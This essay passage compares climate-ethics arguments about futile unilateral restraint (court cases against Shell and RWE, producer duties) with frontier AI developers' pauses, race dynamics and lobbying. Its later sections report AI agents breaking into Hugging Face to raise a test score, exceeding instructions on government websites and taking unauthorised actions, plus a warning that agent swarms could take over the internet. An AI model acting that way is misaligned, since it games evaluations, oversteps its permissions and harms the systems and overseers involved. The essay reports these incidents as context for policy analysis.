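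Scientists can now link particular events to particular producers. InfluenceMap cites a 2025 study by Yann Quilcaille and colleagues, who found that the emissions of any one of the 14 largest producers were enough to make possible more than 50 heatwaves that would otherwise have been virtually impossible. Sinnott-Armstrong's reply that one drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for climate change is much harder to apply to these companies. But the study compares the actual world with one in which nobody emitted those tonnes, so it does not show that the heatwaves would have been avoided if one company had stayed out of the business.

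### How courts have treated the defence

#### Milieudefensie v Shell

The Dutch environmental group Milieudefensie sued Shell to make it cut its emissions faster. The Hague District Court (2021) ordered a net cut of 45% by 2030, compared with 2019. Shell had to achieve this in its own operations and make its best efforts to achieve it for its suppliers and customers. Shell argued that other companies would supply whatever fuel it withheld. The judges doubted that others would replace all of it, and held that Shell was responsible for its own part even though it could not solve the problem alone. They reasoned that every tonne avoided leaves more room in the carbon budget. The Dutch Supreme Court had rejected a similar defence from the Dutch government in the *Urgenda* case in 2019.

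The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in November 2024 but agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions. The judges derived the duty from the general standard of care in Dutch law, interpreted in light of human rights. They said that what the standard requires of a company depends partly on how serious the danger is, how much the company contributed to it, and how much it can do to combat it. They concluded that companies like Shell have this duty even if no regulation explicitly imposes it. This contradicts Johnson's view that there is no obligation before there is an agreement. But Johnson was discussing users too small to make much difference, and the court's second and third factors would excuse most of them.

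Milieudefensie lost because the judges could not determine how much Shell had to cut its emissions. A world average of 45% does not show what one oil and gas company must do, since countries and sectors need to cut emissions at different rates. Shell already planned cuts of about that size in its own operations, so the remaining dispute was over emissions from the products it sells, which Insurance Journal puts at around 90% of Shell's total.

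The court accepted a substitution argument about those emissions, an issue on which Milieudefensie had filed a separate pleading, *Effectiveness of the reduction obligation* (2024). According to Lexxion's *Climate Litigation Brief #4/2024* (2024), the judges thought an order would be ineffective because other companies could take over Shell's business of buying and reselling oil and gas. The argument is more convincing for reselling than for extraction. Another trader can step in without any rise in the price when a trader stops handling someone else's oil, because the well keeps running. But if a company leaves its own oil in the ground, rivals can replace it only by pumping more. The court remarked that Shell's planned investments in new oil and gas fields might conflict with its duty, although Milieudefensie had not asked for a ruling on them. The Carbon Majors figures, which exclude resold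 fuel, are therefore a better guide than Shell's total sales to what the company could change.

The ruling also shows how a regulation can make restraint futile. Under the European Union's original emissions trading system, governments fix the total number of permits, and companies trade them. If one company cuts its emissions and sells its spare permits, another can use them to emit more. The judges noted that this system did not fit well with an order requiring Shell to cut its covered emissions by a set percentage. But the system covers only a small part of Shell's emissions, 7.6% by Milieudefensie's estimate.

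Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, where the two sides argued the case on 22 May 2026. Milieudefensie (2026) maintains that the law allows judges to impose a specific percentage. The court's Advocate General, who gives it independent advice, should publish an opinion by early 2027, and Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027.

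#### Lliuya v RWE

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, lives below a glacial lake that could flood his town. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE, asking it to pay a share of the cost of protecting the town equal to its share of the world's historical emissions. He used a figure of 0.47%, which came to roughly €17,000. InfluenceMap's current figure is 0.37%.

The Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed the claim in May 2025 because an expert put the chance of a flood reaching the claimant's house in the next 30 years at only about 1%. But the judges held that German law could in principle make a large emitter pay for protection against climate damage in proportion to its share of emissions, so a small share would reduce the amount owed but not eliminate it. They also did not think the distance between Germany and Peru ruled out such a claim.

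Lliuya asked RWE to pay for emissions it had already released, so he did not need to show that the lake would have been safe if RWE had never existed, or that no other company would have burned the coal in its place. The judges dismissed the case over the flood risk before they had to decide whether RWE's emissions had contributed to it, so InfluenceMap overstates the result when it says the court accepted scientific evidence connecting companies' emissions to environmental impacts.

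#### Finch v Surrey

The UK Supreme Court dealt with substitution more directly in *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024). The council had allowed a company to drill for oil at Horse Hill, near Gatwick Airport, after an environmental assessment that counted only the emissions from the site. Burning the oil would release around 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than 70 times the site's emissions. The judges held, by three to two, that the council should have considered the emissions from burning the oil, since everyone agreed that customers would inevitably burn it.

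Lord Leggatt, writing for the majority, did not accept that leaving oil in the ground simply moves production elsewhere. He cited a United Nations report on fossil fuel production, which found that each barrel left undeveloped in one region reduces long-term world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels. With a demand elasticity of 0.3, these figures match the rows for supply elasticities of 1.2 and 0.2 in the table above. The two dissenting judges thought that emissions from burning the oil were a matter for national policy, not for a local planning authority.

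The ruling is about what officials must consider before they decide. A council can still approve an oil well after considering all its emissions, and the judges did not say that the oil company had a duty to leave the oil in the ground.

In a similar dispute, Boulder County in Colorado and two other local governments sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor in 2018 for the cost of climate damage. The US Supreme Court is considering whether they can bring such claims under state law, as Donovan (2026) reported in *Big Oil on Trial*. That question concerns which law applies, so the Court may answer it without addressing whether one company's emissions matter.

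Judges have been much less willing to excuse a company because its share of emissions is small than because an order against it would achieve nothing. A company's share doesn't determine whether rivals would replace its output. Shell causes only about 1% of emissions whether or not its rivals would replace its oil, and a company with a tenth of that share could still reduce emissions meaningfully by stopping production if nobody replaced it.

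### Influence beyond the fuel itself

A traveller's effect on the climate comes almost entirely from the fuel they use. A producer can also affect how much fuel the world will burn decades from now through what it builds and says.

Once a company has paid for a pipeline or an offshore platform, it can usually make money by running it even at prices that would never have justified building it. Every new project therefore makes later cuts harder. Oil Change International's *Existing Fossil Fuels Threaten Pollution 7x the 1.5°C Carbon Budget* (2026) estimates that existing extraction projects would emit nearly seven times what the world can still emit while limiting warming to 1.5°C. The group campaigns against fossil fuels, and a looser temperature limit would give a lower ratio. But if the true ratio is even half as high, any new oil field means that more existing ones have to close early.

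Producers can also shrink without closing anything, because oil fields run down. Woods has described ExxonMobil as being in "a depletion business", according to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*. He meant that the world needs continued investment, but a company can also cut its production gradually by not replacing the fields it uses up. This is much less disruptive than the sudden shutdown people often imagine when they discuss unilateral restraint.

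#### Lobbying

InfluenceMap grades companies from A+ to F on whether their lobbying supports climate policy, based on its own view of what good climate policy is. Of the nine largest investor-owned producers it has graded, five received a D or worse and none did better than a C. ExxonMobil received a D, Chevron a D−, and Shell and BP a C−. None of the large state-owned producers did better than a C−, but their grades rest on less evidence because they disclose less about their lobbying.

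State-owned producers may not need to lobby much, because their owners negotiate the rules. At the COP30 climate summit in Brazil in November 2025, more than 80 countries supported a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels, and a group of producing countries blocked it. Inside Climate News reports that 17 of the 20 largest emitters in the Carbon Majors database belong to countries that opposed it. Gilliver (2026) writes that the companies themselves blocked the roadmap. Governments formally did so, but Saudi Aramco and the Saudi government have largely the same interests.

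Johnson's excuse for firms does not cover those that oppose collective agreements, so a producer that lobbies against climate laws cannot use the absence of those laws as an excuse. Such a producer also affects emissions by more than its own output. Suppose a company responsible for 1% of the world's emissions delays by one year a law that would have cut world emissions by 2%. The delay does as much harm as two years of the company's production, before accounting for substitution.

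#### Public messages

In the mid-2000s BP ran an advertising campaign about people's personal carbon footprints and offered an online calculator to work them out. The campaign helped make the idea of an environmental footprint popular, though BP did not invent it. Beck sees this kind of message as part of the industry's shift from denying climate change to stressing individual morality. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2021), found a similar emphasis at ExxonMobil, whose public statements tended to present the company as merely meeting consumers' demand for energy.

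If flights do harm in expectation, people have a reason to know how much they emit, whoever tells them. The personal footprint message, however, misleads by omission. A customer who used BP's calculator learned how many tonnes came from their car, but not that BP produced fuel that released hundreds of millions of tonnes a year. The message also encourages people to judge climate advocates by their flights and electricity bills, which makes the charge of hypocrisy more effective.

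### What producers owe

In *Responsible for what?* (2017), the Oxford philosopher Henry Shue bases the responsibilities of large fossil fuel producers on the duty not to harm others, which applies to companies whether or not governments enforce it. A company that learns its product is dangerous when used as intended ought to make it safe or replace it with something that is. For an oil company, this could mean capturing the carbon or moving into other kinds of energy. Producers that knew about the danger and delayed the response bear more responsibility than those that did not. Beck notes that, from the 1970s onwards, ExxonMobil's own scientists accurately predicted global warming.

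This argument is less vulnerable to substitution than one based on expected harm. People do not usually think a company may sell a dangerous toy just because another company would sell it. Skjerve and Lavik's pharmacist, who sells nasal spray to men who will use it to make drugs, is a similar case. But people depend on fuel much more than on a dangerous toy. If every producer stopped tomorrow, hospitals would lose power and many people would go hungry. A duty to wind production down while alternatives grow is therefore more plausible than a duty to stop at once.

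Johnson's point that a firm acting alone might only threaten its own survival is a better excuse for some producers than for others. A coal company with one mine and no other business might close without noticeably affecting the world's use of coal. ExxonMobil and Saudi Aramco have large profits, skilled engineers and many years in which to change, so they could give up a lot before risking their survival. A government that relies on oil to pay for schools and pensions is in a harder position than a company that mainly owes dividends to shareholders, although governments have more power to change the rules.

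### Four tests

The differences between a traveller and a major producer suggest four questions to ask of anyone who says that holding back alone would be pointless:

1. **Share of the total.** How much of the harmful activity would stop if this party stopped all of its part in it? The question covers everything the party does, not each act separately.
2. **Replaceability.** How much of that activity would others take over?
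3. **Influence on rivals.** Would the party's restraint lead competitors to hold back too, or does its activity push them to do more?
4. **Influence on the rules.** How much can the party do to bring about or block a binding limit, and would holding back make it better or worse at this?

We can multiply the answers to the first two questions. ExxonMobil accounted for 1.58% of world emissions in 2024. If it stopped producing and a third of its fuel stayed unused, world emissions would fall by about 0.5%. The third and fourth answers can raise or lower this result, but they are much harder to quantify.

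| Test | Airline passenger | Trader reselling others' oil | ExxonMobil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the total | Less than a billionth of a year's emissions | Can look large, but adds no oil to the market | 1.58% in 2024 |
| Replaceability | About one-third | Nearly complete | About two-thirds |
| Influence on rivals | Mostly friends and colleagues | Little | Uncertain |
| Influence on the rules | A vote and any campaigning | Depends on its lobbying | Considerable |

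The replaceability figures use elasticities of 0.3 and 0.6, so they would change with better estimates. The trader's case shows that the first test is not enough, because a company can handle an enormous amount of oil and still change very little by withdrawing.

BP is the closest thing to a trial of the third test among the large oil companies. In 2020 it announced a plan to cut its oil and gas production by 40% by 2030, partly by selling fields. ExxonMobil and Chevron did not follow. BP reduced the target to 25% in 2023 and abandoned it in 2025, under pressure from investors who wanted higher returns. This shows that a company with nearly 1% of the world's emissions may have little influence over competitors who think they can profit from its withdrawal. One case cannot show that restraint never spreads, especially since BP gave up before its rivals could see whether the plan worked.

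Small producers can sometimes do better on the third test than on the first. Denmark, which extracts very little of the world's oil, stopped offering new licences in 2020 and decided to end production by 2050. In 2021 it and Costa Rica founded the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance, whose members commit to winding down production or take steps towards it. Several other governments have joined but none of the largest producers have, so the countries following Denmark's example are mainly ones that had little oil to give up.

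## How much one frontier developer changes the course of AI

Saudi Aramco, the largest fossil fuel producer, accounts for about 4% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used roughly 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. By share of the total, a frontier developer looks far more like a major fossil fuel producer than an airline passenger. The comparison is less clear on the other three tests: replaceability, influence on rivals and influence on the rules.

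### Who is at the frontier

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American companies at the frontier, facing dozens of Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the five American developers with the most computing power. Its estimates are in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. The last column divides each estimate by 16 million, Epoch AI's main estimate of the world total in operation.

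| Developer | Computing power, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of the five | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 28% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 26% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 19% | 7% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 16% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 10% | 4% |

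The world total could be as low as 12 million, which would raise Anthropic's share to 10%. The figures are also a year old. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times what it was a year earlier (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

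EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecasts that 30% of American internet users will use ChatGPT weekly in 2026, 21.8% will use Google's Gemini and only 5.4% will use Claude, because Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. How much a developer's share of use matters depends on the harm. Harm from AI helping with fraud or replacing workers probably grows with use. If the danger is a model that nobody can control, who trains the most capable models matters much more.

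A developer's share of computing power also overstates how much computing power would be lost if it stopped. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and Anthropic has rented an entire data centre from SpaceX, a direct competitor. If Anthropic gave up its leases, the owners could rent the same chips to someone else. In this respect, a developer is like a trader who resells other companies' oil. But a developer's spending also helps fund new chips. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. If it withdrew, suppliers would probably build somewhat less in later years.

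### How long the leads are

The top American AI developers often overtake one another, and their leads are short. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each fallen several months behind the best models and then caught up.

Chinese developers are further behind, though by how much is disputed. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that the best Chinese models have trailed by between four and 14 months, with an average of seven. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind.

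Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. The gap is longer in cybersecurity. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October.

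For a few weeks in the summer, Chinese models seemed to have caught up with American ones. The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in one popular text ranking while costing 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months. A developer can overtake older American models with one strong release and still be unable to keep pace with the next ones.

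### A six-month pause by a leader two months ahead

The numbers in this example are invented. The leading developer is six months from training a model with some dangerous capability, and its nearest rival is two months behind. The leader then stops all its frontier work for six months.

| What the rival does | Leader gets there | Rival gets there | Delay to the first such model |
|---|---|---|---|
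| (No pause by anyone) | Month 6 | Month 8 | None |
| Carries on as before | Month 12 | Month 8 | 2 months |
| Speeds up and saves a month | Month 12 | Month 7 | 1 month |
| Goes 20% slower once it has nobody to follow | Month 12 | Month 9.5 | 3.5 months |
| Pauses for three months | Month 12 | Month 11 | 5 months |
| Pauses for six months | Month 12 | Month 14 | 6 months |

If the rival carries on as before, the pause delays the date by its own length or the length of the lead, whichever is shorter. The last four months of the pause come after the rival has caught up, so they put the leader behind without delaying the date any further. A company in second place that paused alone would not delay the date at all. Oil works differently, because a producer that withholds twice as much oil keeps roughly twice as much from being burned.

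Two months still matters. If two more months of safety research lowered the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by 0.1 percentage points, the pause would save a thousand lives in expectation. The leader could also get the whole benefit by pausing for only two months, and it would then be level with its rival.

The calculation assumes that the leader stops everything. Delaying only the main training run achieves much less, because research continues in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) models a six-week delay to the main training run. The median result is that dangerous capabilities arrive two or three days later, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

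### The case that others would fill the gap

A developer can argue that its restraint would be futile because nearly everything it uses is available to its rivals. They can rent the same chips, hire its researchers and serve its customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, can already do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Catching up is also cheap. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025 (according to CAISI), less than Anthropic now takes in every day.

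The argument also applies to the United States as a whole. If every American developer paused for two years while Chinese developers, who are seven months behind, kept their usual pace, the frontier would be delayed by only seven months. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and concludes that such a slowdown probably requires an agreement with China.

One developer's restraint could even do harm if a less careful developer takes its place. A barrel of oil does about as much damage whoever pumps it, but a careless developer's model may be more dangerous than a careful one's. Users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and some of these models can already carry out serious attacks. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

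This is a good case that a pause by one company would delay AI progress by months rather than years. It does not show that the delay would be zero, and it relies on lags that researchers measured while the followers had someone to follow. Some followers learn by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers, along with American export controls on chips. China's six leading AI firms also earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they have less to spend on advancing the frontier themselves. If the leaders stopped, the followers might reach today's frontier on schedule and then slow down, as in the fourth row of the table. Nobody has observed this, so the 20% in that row is a guess.

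### What rivals copy

Developers respond to one another's releases. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI had not published its training method, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. When OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead more recently, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk responded by spending heavily. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reports that Meta put $14.3 billion into the data company Scale AI and that Musk agreed to buy the coding company Cursor for $60 billion.

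Safety practices seem to spread too. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The order suggests imitation, but governments were asking all three companies for such policies at the time, so some of them might have written one anyway.

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", which relies on this kind of imitation. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they may have to match its practices to compete for staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it. This is a founder's own account, and no one has tested it independently.

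Amodei also acknowledges a conflict within the strategy, because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but its lead makes the whole field move faster. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both. If the safety standards at the "top" are still far too low, as Mowshowitz believes, a small gain in safety does not justify a faster race. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place, so setting an example is not by itself a reason to be first. He would presumably answer that an example set from first place has enough extra force to justify the extra speed. The disagreement depends on the size of these two effects, which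 neither writer estimates.

The recruiting story also shows why rivals might copy a safety practice but not a pause. Adopting the practice attracts better candidates, while pausing makes a company lose ground to everyone who doesn't pause. Amodei's evidence that good practices spread is therefore weak evidence that restraint would spread too. It is better evidence that one developer has some influence, because a company that speeds up its rivals by being ahead would probably slow them at least a little by dropping back.

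### Few enough to notice

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that in a very large group, one member's contribution has no noticeable effect on the others, so nobody reacts to it. A wheat farmer who grows less, for example, does not change what other farmers plant. In a small group, members notice what the others do and respond, as the few large firms in a concentrated industry do when one of them changes its prices. Frontier developers are in a small group, unlike Johnson's herders and most emitters, who are in a large one.

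Olson also saw that in a small enough group, one member may gain so much from the common good that it is worth providing alone. Each of the ten emitters described earlier gained 3 units by emitting and did 10 units of damage, but bore only 1 unit of that damage itself. If the same damage fell on only three parties, each would bear about 3.3 units and would do better by holding back, even if the other two kept emitting. This does not apply well to AI, because although only a handful of companies get the profits, a disaster would fall on billions of other people. Each company therefore still bears only a tiny part of the damage it risks.

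One part of the climate comparison does carry over, since rivals notice and respond to what a developer does. A developer's pause could encourage others to pause, especially if it promised to resume if they did not. But rivals could also take advantage of the pause. Outsiders can see a new product more easily than a training run, so a company that wants its restraint to influence rivals has to let somebody verify that restraint.

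### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how teams might behave when competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

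A disaster is worth 0 to every team and a safe win is worth 1 to the winner. A safe win by a rival is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D, the leader's choice works out as follows:

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by going just below s − D.
2. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the second team, while losing is worth s(1 − e).
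3. The second team therefore cuts its safety and wins if s − D is more than s(1 − e), which is the case when s is more than D/e.
4. So the leader chooses s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1.

The leading team can take more safety precautions when its lead is longer and there is less enmity between teams. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.5.

| What happens | Lead (D) | Winner's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
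|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| The second team drops out | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| The leader drops out | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| The leader falls back level with the second team | 0 | 0 | 100% |

In this example, the second team does the most good by quitting, even though it was not going to win, because its pursuit forced the leader to cut corners. The pause illustration assumed that the leader's behaviour would stay the same, so a second-placed company changed nothing by stopping. The worst outcome occurs when the leader loses its advantage and gets no safety in return. A leader that spends its lead on safety work corresponds to a higher s.

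The percentages are far too extreme to be forecasts, because Armstrong and his colleagues assumed that the teams choose only once, that the winner takes everything, and that nobody can make an agreement. They also found that teams can become more dangerous when they know more about each other. In Olson's account, small groups work because their members can see one another and respond over time, whereas these teams cannot reward a rival for holding back. Information about rivals probably helps developers only if they can use it to keep a bargain.

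### Money for and against AI laws

AI companies are spending more than ever on lobbying in the US. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, while Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft $5 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. These totals do not show what the companies lobbied for.

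Their election spending is easier to interpret. AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to political groups before the November midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to two opposing networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes both:

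- Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and other large donations came from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Anna Brockman.
- Public First campaigns for stronger safeguards, with substantial support from Anthropic.

The two networks fought hardest over the New York legislator Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. He lost the primary, but to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, most of the Republicans that either network backed in close races also lost. So one developer's spending may have less effect than its size suggests, partly because others in the industry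 are spending against it.

A frontier developer still has far more influence over the rules than any traveller. Its chief executive can publish a draft law and expect officials to read it. At least one frontier developer is paying for a campaign to regulate its own industry, unlike the large oil companies, which InfluenceMap mostly grades poorly for their lobbying. Holding back on frontier models could weaken that campaign, because selling them provides the money and the access. It could also make the campaign more believable, if audiences judge companies as they judged the climate advocates in the experiments.

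### Emitter, producer or rival

A frontier developer differs from a single emitter in almost every respect. An airline passenger is one of billions and has little effect on the airline's competitors or on the law. The two are similar only in being replaceable, and the developer is only partly so, since a pause by a leading developer would probably delay frontier progress by weeks or months.

A major oil producer is a closer comparison for a frontier AI developer. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, compared AI developers with oil companies in 2024. Both kinds of company have a measurable share of the total, know that their product is dangerous and have enough money to influence the laws that govern it. The comparison works quite well for harms that grow with use, because if one company sells less, rivals replace only some of those sales and total harm falls.

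A company's share of computing power or revenue is a poor guide to its share of the danger that worries Amodei and Mowshowitz most. Climate change results from total emissions, and a tonne from Shell adds as much as a tonne from Saudi Aramco. An AI disaster might come from one model, so a small developer could cause all of it. That developer would have a weaker excuse than an oil company because, like Johnson's poisoner, it would have controlled everything that went wrong.

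Frontier developers are better described as a few rivals who watch each other. In climate ethics, neither the traveller nor the oil company has much reason to think its conduct will determine how careful others are. For a frontier developer, the largest effect of its conduct may be its influence on its rivals, which could make them more careful or less.

To justify staying in the race, a developer has to claim that its presence makes its rivals safer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a careful company's models have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, that each of its two rivals' models have a 3% chance, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 6.9%. Without the careful company it is about 5.9%, so even the most careful of the three adds about one percentage point of risk if its presence doesn't affect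 the others. To offset that, it would have to lower each rival's chance from 3% to about 2.5%.

Amodei's claim that Anthropic can reduce the overall risk from AI, compared with a world without it, implies that its influence is at least that large. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic also makes its rivals race faster, the risk from those rivals could rise instead. The result also depends on each developer's chance of causing a disaster being independent of the others'. If every developer uses similar methods and a disaster would come from a flaw they all share, removing one of the three would hardly change the total risk.

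## Which defences of the flying advocate hold for an AI developer

Frontier developers spent the second half of 2026 asking governments to limit what they do, and adopted a few limits on their own. Several of them explain the gap between the limits they requested and those they adopted much as climate scientists explain why they still fly. Some of these explanations work better for a company than for a traveller, and others work much worse.

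### The calls for pacing

In June 2026, Anthropic said that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. The same week, OpenAI argued that governments, "not private companies acting alone", had to set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Amodei also wanted governments to be able to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

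The calls became more urgent in July, after OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to raise their score. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. One signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", Axios reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

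In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was speeding up its own development, and a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps, which need not happen in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination between them are legally difficult.
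- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all backed this call, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

The law that Amodei outlined in November would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also let the government block training or deployment when safety had not kept up with capabilities. Its speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

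On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the essay *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They propose a series of thresholds, and developers would have to show at each one that their safeguards were adequate before going further. They did not specify the first threshold or how to pass it, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

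### What the companies did alone

OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. On 18 August its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, were still on hold. The company said it had "incurred great cost" in adding safeguards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it said it was also being cautious because of early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the highest level of cyberattack capability in its safety framework. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

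Later that month OpenAI paused training again, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

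Anthropic's own agents took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests, and the company responded by pausing some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In September it committed to embedded evaluators. In November it announced a 14-day version of the waiting period and a delay to its next pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

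| Company | Step | Length | Did an incident prompt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July pause in training | Two weeks, longer for the largest runs | Yes |
| Anthropic | Summer pause in higher-risk training | Several weeks | Yes |
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators | Ongoing | Partly |
| OpenAI | September pause in training | Until it has added safeguards | Yes |
| Anthropic | Wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days for each model | No |
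| Anthropic | Delay to the next pretraining run | At least six weeks | No |

A pause after an incident is more like an airline grounding its planes after a crash than a passenger giving up flying. The company is making its own operations safe, which it ought to do whatever its rivals do. The last two steps are closer to unilateral restraint, although Anthropic also wanted the six weeks to improve its security and the next model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions.

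### Holding back alone

A passenger's simplest defence is that staying at home would change nothing. AI developers seldom make such a strong claim about holding back. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that OpenAI should stop scaling up its models when necessary, even if other companies don't, but thinks it cannot make AI safe alone, according to *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*. Axios reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, applied the argument to the whole country, saying that "the Chinese won't pause".

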